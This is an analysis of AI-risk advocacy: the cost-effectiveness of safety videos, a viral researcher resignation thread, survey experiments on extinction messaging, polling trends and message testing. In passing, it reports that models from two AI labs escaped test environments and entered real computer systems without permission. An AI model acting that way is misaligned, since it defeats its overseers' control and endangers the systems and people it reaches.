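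One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly about AI and jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, and many are in East Africa or the African diaspora. She said being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". Her followers are unlikely to come across an X account that posts shoggoth memes, so she probably reaches more new people per view than a creator whose fans already follow AI news.

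Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the research nonprofit Palisade, told the fellows to drop technical terms, because "No one will understand you." He practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that they wanted to hear more when he said he thought everyone might die. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the fellows that one of his videos had flopped until he changed a word in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. The video apparently stayed the same, so view counts partly depend on how tempting the title is.

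### What a minute of attention costs

Sponsors need to know what they get for their money, and views are a poor guide, since a ten-second clip and an hour-long documentary each count as one. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a better unit. GiveWell is an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the two wanted something similar for AI safety, starting with YouTube. Their formula is:

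Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. For example, if 300,000 people start a ten-minute video and watch a third of it on average, that makes a million viewer-minutes. The other three are ratings that whoever uses the formula has to choose:

- Qa is for the audience. A random person counts as 1, and influential people count for more. An audience consisting only of the American president might get a billion.
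- Qf is for how important the message is and how well the video gets it across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If a funder would give up three minutes of some video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is one third.
- Qm is for how close the message is to the one the funder wants, from -1 to 1. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give a video that calls for a pause 0.5.

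Dividing the result by the cost gives minutes per dollar. The cost includes the creator's time, even if unpaid, and advertising income is subtracted from it.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles's channel at a total cost of about $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. They rated his audience at 12. If the other two ratings are both 1, as they should be because his channel sets the standard, the result is about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

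Most of that number comes from the 12. Abramovitch explained that he had asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they knew, and that everyone named Miles first. Three also said they worked in the field because of him. But people who already know several such channels are the kind of people Miles would have recruited, so they may not be typical of his viewers. The rating also makes sense for a donor who wants more researchers, but much less sense for ControlAI, which wants to reach ordinary voters.

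Even without the ratings, 31.6 minutes per dollar compares well with the alternatives. Abramovitch and Chen worked out that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of attention through YouTube or Super Bowl advertising, and 10 minutes if people are paid the world's average wage to watch. These comparisons leave out the cost of making the advert or video, so the real gap is probably larger.

They put good channels at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and concluded that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts and short clips. A creator of TikTok clips soon disputed the result for short clips, replying that they had undercounted his viewing time by roughly a factor of ten and overstated his costs threefold. With his own numbers he got 389 minutes per dollar instead of the 18 they had listed. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the viewing data but defended the costs, arguing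 that the creator's weeks of unpaid work should count. He thought the right figure was $26,000, against the creator's $8,000. Using the creator's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost gives about 120 minutes per dollar, nearly seven times the original figure.

The same creator found other errors. Abramovitch and Chen had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast had about 1 million, while three films about killer drones and nuclear war together had about 12 million. The pair had also assumed that people watch a third of each podcast, but viewers watched about 12% of the creator's own most popular ones. Some podcasts had also paid YouTube for promotion, which shows up as many views with suspiciously few likes. Abramovitch replied that this was fine as long as the total included the cost of the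 promotion.

The costs can also be hard to find. Rational Animations, a channel of elaborate cartoons, was estimated to have cost about $3.5 million, based on its public grants plus 10% for unknown donors. The channel later said it had spent about $4.4 million.

The method is useful, but the rankings are fragile. Mox, a community space in San Francisco, nevertheless used a figure of this kind to justify a larger programme. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers twenty people three months of full-time paid work, on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure is an average across existing channels, some of which took years to build an audience. New creators would probably do worse at first, and Abramovitch and Chen warned that the average differs from what an extra dollar would achieve. Their formula also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind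 or did anything afterwards.

### Jacob Coxon's thread

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread on X reached far more people than any sponsored video, and no one has shown that it cost anything to post. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in seven posts on the evening of 8 September 2026, California time. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

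The thread had more than 100 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Earlier resignations had drawn far fewer views. Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

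These figures count views, but some reports treated them as counts of people. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Lichtenberg wrote at one point of 100 million accounts. The number of people was probably much smaller. X counted the earlier posts in views too, so the comparison with Leike and Sharma is still reasonably fair, and a few extra days of counting can't explain a gap of 28 times or more.

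Some of the obvious explanations for the thread's reach don't fit the timing. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares in it, and people may well trust him more because he gave up money to speak, though he still has shares in OpenAI. But the detail about his Anthropic shares came out in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* when the thread already had more than 115 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but this too probably came after most of the views.

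Coxon's former colleagues soon supported him under their own names, which made him harder to dismiss as a disgruntled employee. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (the work of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had quoted this reply by about half past midnight in California, within hours of the thread appearing. Two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed him, and one, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate".

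But support from insiders can't be enough by itself. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. By Lichtenberg's account, the letter was notable but had nothing like the same effect. It was much milder than a man quitting his job because he thinks his employer might get everyone killed.

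The wording of Coxon's thread may have helped for the same reason. The thread was about the reader's own life. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which a reader could easily take for office politics. Lichtenberg therefore seems wrong to call the two posts "nearly identical". Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was as alarming as Coxon's thread but much vaguer.

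Events over the summer also made the danger easier to picture. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Leike had no such incident to cite in 2024, and Sharma resigned months before these happened. Coxon mentioned such incidents when he explained his decision to Axios. But the July letter also followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped, so the incidents don't explain the difference between the two cases.

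Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is anger about data centres. Several polling groups found that American opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to a majority against them. By September, at least 71% of respondents opposed a local data centre in surveys by Gallup and by the Economist with YouGov, and 77% in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about higher electricity bills. Lichtenberg says that Hinton and Leike spoke when the public had no complaint against the industry, Sharma resigned just as opinion was changing, and Coxon found an audience ready to believe the worst.

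This fits the order of events, but at first the sizes of the two increases don't seem to match. Opposition rose from a small majority to about 71%, while views rose more than a hundredfold between Sharma and Coxon. Also, people who worry about their electricity bill don't necessarily worry about extinction.

Small causes can produce a large response when people share a post. Suppose each person who shares it leads, on average, 0.9 others to share it. One share then produces 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 shares in all. If the average rises to 0.99, the total is 100. Above 1, the post keeps spreading until it starts to run out of new people. A slightly angrier public, a reply from Hubinger and a summer of bad news could each have raised the average a little and together made an enormous difference. So nobody can infer from the size of the response that it had one big cause.

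Chance matters for the same reason. A repost from one popular account in the first hour may give a message enough reach to keep spreading, while an equally good message without that repost soon disappears.

Two well-known theories describe how people come to believe what they keep seeing. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. In an information cascade, people copy others because they reasonably assume the others know something.

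The second kind can go wrong. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is credible, each person's private judgement is right two times out of three, and everyone can see what the earlier people decided. If the first two both call it credible, the third should agree even if her own judgement is against it, because two judgements outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so from the third person on, decisions add no information. If the warning is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two both get it wrong and everyone else follows them.

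Lichtenberg points out that both kinds of cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to think he is more likely to be right than Leike or Hinton. Many of the views may also have come from people who shared the thread to make fun of it, and a view count doesn't distinguish them from those who agreed.

#### Did anyone organise it?

The last proposed explanation is publicity work. Coxon wrote in the thread that it was not a marketing stunt, and he reportedly insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (Pirate Wires, 2026) cites unnamed sources who disputed this, saying that DEY., a PR firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said the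 firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

The second claim is more serious. Someone who wakes up to 100 million views and many calls from journalists might easily accept help with them. If Coxon did, it matters mainly whether he had already accepted it when he said he was working alone. But if the firm booked Soares because it knew what was coming, somebody had planned at least part of the publicity beforehand. This claim rests on a single anonymous source, and Soares had plenty of other reasons to give interviews, since he had co-written a bestseller on the subject.

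Goertzel, who has long worked on building human-level AI, makes a broader accusation, that Coxon belonged to effective altruism before he joined either company. The movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and funds much of the work on AI safety. Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics with technology, and reportedly received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that is one of the movement's main funders. Goertzel admits that the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public and that the exact amount is online gossip. He also accepts that Coxon is a capable researcher whose fear seems sincere.

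If Goertzel is right about Coxon's background, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he trained a model, and readers who imagined a programmer shocked by what he saw at work were wrong. That helps in weighing his testimony, but it doesn't show that anybody coordinated the announcement. Goertzel offers only his suspicion that the timing was no coincidence.

Pirate Wires fairly argues, whether or not its sources are right, that the public should know who is behind a message that influences how governments regulate AI. But even a well-planned campaign would explain the interviews much better than the views, since the thread passed 100 million views before most of the interviews took place. By comparison, ControlAI, which openly pays for publicity, got 1.8 million views from a sponsored episode of one of the best-known science programmes on YouTube.

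## Whether the messages change what people believe

Coxon's thread and the sponsored videos reached many people, but few researchers have run survey experiments to test whether warnings about extinction change anyone's mind. Much of the other evidence comes from volunteers or polls, and both are easy to overinterpret.

### Headlines in a survey

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

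Each participant belonged to one of four groups:

- One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.
- Another read five about harms that AI already does to society.
- Another read five about AI's benefits.
- The control group read no headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what each group read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

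Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. That is a fair amount for five headlines, but still a small change in belief.

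The result is a bit less solid than it looks. When Hoes and Gilardi used a longer scale, from 1 to 10, in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller and could be due to chance. They also realised after the first experiment that their question didn't separate what people think is possible from what they think is likely. Someone who moved from "AI could never do that" to "AI could do that, but it won't" would give a higher rating without expecting it to happen. They added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how bad it would be, but the main text of the paper reports effects on beliefs about extinction only for the original question. So the experiments are better evidence that headlines make people think AI *could* end humanity than that they make people expect it.

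They were mainly interested in the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If it does, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about things like biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

The messages mostly didn't make people rate AI as less capable of causing present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, the rating rose by 0.18 points out of 5. In the third it rose by 0.12, but that increase was no longer reliable once they corrected for the number of things they were testing. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if all of these were false, the usual 5% threshold would let three or four through by chance, so researchers who test this many have to set a stricter standard.

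One result does fit the complaint. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. That doesn't prove the headlines had no effect. A better reason to discount the result is that the larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero. But that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out some distraction in Britain.

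The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, so their concern about present harms had plenty of room to fall, but it seems to have barely fallen.

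This is decent evidence against distraction in individuals, but many critics worry at least as much about institutions. AlgorithmWatch, for example, complained about where research money goes, and experiments that show people headlines can't test that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves funding, expertise and the attention of regulators as open questions.

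*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also looks at politics and finds little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. This is some evidence against the argument, but it isn't conclusive. Attention to AI of every kind has grown since ChatGPT came out, and attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

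The experiments have two other weaknesses. Participants answered soon after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading anything dramatic about AI. Researchers can avoid this second problem by giving the control group an article about AI that leaves extinction out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, did this with a WIRED piece on blocking malicious uses of AI, while other participants read warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others.

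### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and then took audience questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

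Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both times. Their mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

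The median makes the change look bigger than it was. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer when ranked from lowest to highest, so a few people changing their answers can move it into the next range. Most of the audience, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer before and after. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
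|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two of the ten, so it means very little. It is slightly more interesting that none of the ten went up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found more value in the counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The experts may also have already known the arguments.

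The lack of a control group matters less here than it usually would. Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so outside news can't explain the change, and careless answering should have produced about as many decreases as increases. The bigger problem is that people may have felt they should agree with a persuasive speaker after listening to him for an hour. The survey was anonymous, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if they were the ones he had failed to impress, the average is too high.

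Only the second survey asked people how much they had heard before, so hindsight could account for some of the pattern among newcomers even if prior knowledge made no difference. People who had just learned a lot might decide they had known only "a little", while people who had learned nothing might rate their earlier knowledge more highly.

Even so, the result fits the view in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* that people who know little about a subject are the easiest to persuade. Newcomers' estimates rose more than the others', and not just because they had more room to rise, since they didn't start out lower. But these newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about a book on the risk of extinction from AI. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing that risk should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

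### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a much more dramatic result in a small pilot study. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about the dangers of AI: a report that experts are worried, an explanation of how an AI might take its goals too literally, a comparison of superintelligence to something familiar, or a story about people gradually losing control. Participants spent about three minutes on the text and its questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who said they were much more concerned, and about 80% said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

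Wilson concludes that public opinion on this is "highly tractable". His study can't support that.

He didn't measure anyone's concern before and after. He asked people whether the text had changed it, and people are bad at answering that kind of question. To answer well, they would have to remember how concerned they were three minutes ago and work out how concerned they would be now if they had read something else. It is much easier to notice that the text was alarming and tick "more concerned". It is also polite, particularly for the 20 participants who were Wilson's friends and family. (The other 80 came from Prolific.)

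Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 79% comes from this. If another hundred people had read about the history of chess computers for three minutes, and 40% had said they were more concerned about AI, the original text would account for only about 39 percentage points. If 70% had said so, it would account for about 9.

Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 and takes it to mean that the reading had a moderate impact on concern. But the statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much the four groups differ from each other. If all four texts had greatly but equally increased concern, it would be zero. It therefore estimates how much the choice of text matters, and the differences between the groups were small enough that they could be due to chance (p = 0.179). The story about losing control did best and the explanation of literal goals did worst, but with so few readers per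 text, this is only a reason to run a bigger study.

The texts may still have worked. Hoes and Gilardi found an effect with headlines alone, and it would be odd if a well-chosen article had none, but the pilot can't measure how large that effect is.

### From paid readers to passers-by

Prolific pays people to read what researchers show them, and the Harvard audience chose to spend an evening on the subject. Most campaign messages have to reach people who are scrolling past memes, who are not paid to read them and have not set aside time for the subject. We should expect a smaller effect on these people, but it is unclear how much smaller.

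There seems to be no good field experiment on extinction messages, but there is one on persuasion by chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and got 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their existing opinion on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everybody) whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

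The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects come to roughly 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively.

Part of the reason is that many people never received the message. After five weeks, only a third of those with the chatbot that argued quietly had had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to raise that share, but it still reached only 60%.

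But this can't explain the whole gap. If the quiet arguments had no effect on the 40% who never saw one, the average effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057, which is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap is probably because the message was so faint, with people seeing only a remark or two about basic income inside an answer about something else, sometimes weeks before the final survey.

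This is only an analogy, since a chatbot differs from a post on X, basic income is a different subject from death, and a campaigner who says everyone will die is persuading openly. But the warning about method still applies. An experiment that makes sure people pay attention measures a message's effect under that condition, and campaigners can't assume that people will pay attention.

A rough formula helps to keep this straight:

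People changed = people reached × share who attend × effect × share that lasts

The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million views. Nobody has measured its effects on viewers, so any claim that it changed what they believe is an assumption.

- People reached: 1.5 million, on the assumption that some people account for more than one view.
- Share who attend: one third. This is a guess at how many watch, and follow, the part about the danger.
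- Effect: 10%. This is a guess at how many of those people come to think extinction from AI is likely and wouldn't have thought so otherwise. Five headlines had the same effect on the average as one person in four moving up a point, and only some of those people would cross from "unlikely" to "likely".
- Share that lasts: 60%. In a side test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that was left three weeks later.

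Multiplying these gives 1,500,000 × 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.6 = 30,000 people, or 2% of those reached. If each of the last three numbers should be half as big, the answer falls to 3,750. An honest estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so sponsors have reason to doubt anyone who gives a precise one.

We can apply the same formula to the Harvard talk. It reached 180 people, and we can assume they all paid attention. The share who moved up minus the share who moved down gives an effect of 26%, although moving up one range is a lower bar than coming to think extinction likely. If 60% of that effect lasted, the talk changed the views of about 28 people. It was far more effective per person than the video, but it reached too few people to have much effect in total.

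At the other extreme, suppose the 169 million views of Coxon's thread came from 50 million people and 2% of them read it properly. With the other numbers unchanged, it would have persuaded about 60,000 people, only twice as many as a video with a hundredth of the views. This estimate leaves out everyone who heard about the thread from the news, which may well be where most of its influence came from.

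### American opinion since 2023

If campaigns were changing many minds, polls should eventually show it. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times since 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
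| June 2025 | 43% |

The 2023 figures come from YouGov's first report on the subject and a later YouGov (2023) poll, the late-2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

Most of these polls had between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents, so each result could be off by three or four points, and the difference between two results could be off by five or six. The ten-point fall from April 2023 to the end of 2024 is very probably real. The recovery in 2025 is barely large enough to distinguish from sampling error.

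The timing gives little support to the idea that the campaigns raised concern. Concern was highest just after the open letter asking for a pause, then fell for a year and a half while the new advocacy groups were getting started. Wilson complains that extinction had mostly dropped out of the news over this period. If so, people may worry only while the subject is in the news, and persuasion would wear off unless somebody kept repeating the message. The rise in 2025 came before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, so the book can't have caused it.

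Worry about extinction fell in 2024, but general concern about AI stayed roughly level. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed within two points of 52% since then.

Since 2023, worry about extinction from AI has risen mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives by September 2026.

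This counts somewhat against the idea that a threat to everybody will unite everybody. A message that worked only by informing people should have shifted both groups' views at least a little. People seem instead to base their view of extinction partly on their view of the companies, or of the politicians who support those companies, though the poll can't confirm that.

#### How much depends on the question

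Polls with different wordings can't extend this series, because wording strongly affects the answers. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% picked AI, against 55% for nuclear war. Two months later, in a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The book came out between the two polls, but it is unlikely to explain a 37-point difference.

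The gap arises because people asked about AI alone can agree that it is a risk without weighing it against others. When they have to choose between risks, they mostly pick nuclear war or climate change over AI. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, set an even stricter choice by asking for the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

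Questions about concern also get higher numbers than questions about what people expect, since it is reasonable to be concerned about something unlikely. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argued that the wording of YouGov's "how concerned" question probably biases the answers. YouGov found some support for this in its own data. In its second poll of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, and 46% about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who worries that AI will end humanity must also worry that humanity will end. Naming a cause seems to make the danger feel more real.

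Smaller changes made surprisingly little difference. In the first poll of that month, the question about extinction came after one about a six-month pause on some AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov asked about extinction first, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other threats. The result was 46% again. YouGov also gave three random groups different versions of the pause question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's argument for a pause, and 60% with arguments on both sides.

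Two polls can give different results even when both ask what is "likely". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought in June 2026 that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, about half the Yahoo figure from eight months earlier. The questions were worded differently, so the two figures don't show that belief halved. Yahoo's phrase, "destroy humanity", is vaguer than "go extinct" and could also describe a society that AI has ruined but not killed. Advocates who want a high number and sceptics who want a low one can each choose the wording that suits them without lying.

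#### Before and after the September warnings

September 2026 was the best chance so far to see whether a warning could change public opinion. Coxon's thread spread widely, and a week later Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. A clean test would need one pollster to ask the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September.

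The nearest thing to that is a pair of Quinnipiac University polls, which asked Americans in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gives the share who said more harm as 53% and describes this as little changed from March. One of the most widely seen warnings on the subject came between the two polls, but it and everything else that happened in those six months seem to have had little net effect on the answer.

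Some people may still have changed their minds about extinction. A person can decide that AI may kill everyone in ten years and still expect it to be useful in the meantime. The same September poll found 73% concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, which is far above anything in YouGov's series. But "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "will cause the end of", so the difference between 73% and 43% may be mostly due to wording. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

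Other polls from that month are suggestive. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both describe worry as increasing. It probably was, but worry had been increasing among American liberals for some time, and a rise over months or years could have happened mostly before Coxon posted anything.

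Even with a perfect before-and-after poll, it would be hard to separate the effect of his thread from the effect of the news that AI models had escaped from test environments that summer, because there is no group of Americans who missed the news to use as a comparison.

### Why some people disagree

Averages also hide what a message would have to change. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement, the one that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, its researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed. Some people gave more than one reason:

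- 36% said other things mattered more, often climate change.
- 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 21.6% thought AI wasn't a threat yet.
- 8.8% thought people would always control it.
- 8.8% pointed to AI's benefits.
- 5% said that AI wasn't capable of it, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness.
- 2.9% called it science fiction.

The most common objection to the statement is that AI is not as dangerous as nuclear war, and it arises partly because the statement's wording prompts people to compare the two. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Campaigners like the comparison because it makes clear that they aren't talking about job losses. But it seems to lead some people to judge whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, rather than whether AI is dangerous, and they rank AI lower, much as people do in polls that make them choose between risks. Rethink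 Priorities points out that someone can reject the comparison and still think AI is a serious danger. Finding out whether the comparison puts people off would require testing the statement with and without it.

Many of the people who said "not yet" thought that because AI can't wipe us out today, there is no need to worry about it today. Campaigners tend to hear this as a claim about timing and respond with forecasts. But a person who accepts every forecast may still think that governments can deal with the problem when it arrives. Changing their mind would take a different argument about how long preparation takes or whether there would be any warning.

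Some of the objections rest on misunderstandings. Several people wrote that AI only does what someone has programmed it to do, and one admitted to not seeing why nobody could just switch the computer off. A campaigner can answer these objections quickly, but the answers may not change anyone's mind, because people don't always hold a view for the reason they give. Someone who learns that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line may move on to another objection.

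These answers are also more than three years old. One person found it hard to fear a technology when Siri couldn't take down a text message. That was reasonable in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 AI had found proofs that mathematicians had sought for more than a century. The answer "not yet" has probably become less common since 2023, and if it has, AI companies' products may have done more than any campaign to change people's minds.

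## Whether extinction or nearer harms move people to act

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 84% wanted Congress to make sure the country deals with the risk of losing control of AI. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing. But signing something, writing to a politician or turning up in person takes more effort than answering a poll. Campaigners need some of these voters to do so, and disagree about whether warnings about extinction or about jobs are more likely to persuade them.

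### Picking the best and worst message

The main evidence against leading with extinction is the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Respondents saw each message a little over three times on average, usually next to different ones. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

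Survey researchers call this method MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. It makes people choose between messages, because on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5 many people give everything a 4 or a 5, and the messages are hard to tell apart.

Messages about jobs scored highest overall, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

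People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Many of them are presumably retired and not worried about their own jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues take this to mean that people of grandparents' age are especially concerned about what AI will do to society. Some may have been thinking of their own families. If so, a harm can feel close to people it doesn't threaten directly, and campaigners might be able to talk about extinction in the same way.

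### What last place means

An invented example shows what we can and can't learn from these scores. Suppose Ana and Ben each see four messages, and we somehow know, on a scale of 0 to 10, how willing to act each message would make them.

| Message | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9 | 4 |
| Children | 8 | 3 |
| Weapons | 7 | 2 |
| Extinction | 6 | 1 |

Ana and Ben both pick jobs as the best message and extinction as the worst. Each message gains a point for every "best" and loses one for every "worst", so jobs gets +2, extinction gets −2 and the others get 0. But Ana would probably sign a petition about extinction, and Ben probably wouldn't sign one about anything. The scores would be the same if both people were like Ana or both were like Ben, so they don't show how many people would sign.

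Now suppose we show Ana the extinction message alongside three she finds dull, about AI-written songs, chatbots that waste her time and ugly AI pictures. She picks the extinction message as best, so it gets +1 from her, although she is no more willing to act on it than before. A MaxDiff score is relative to the other messages in the test, so one message has to come last even if they all work.

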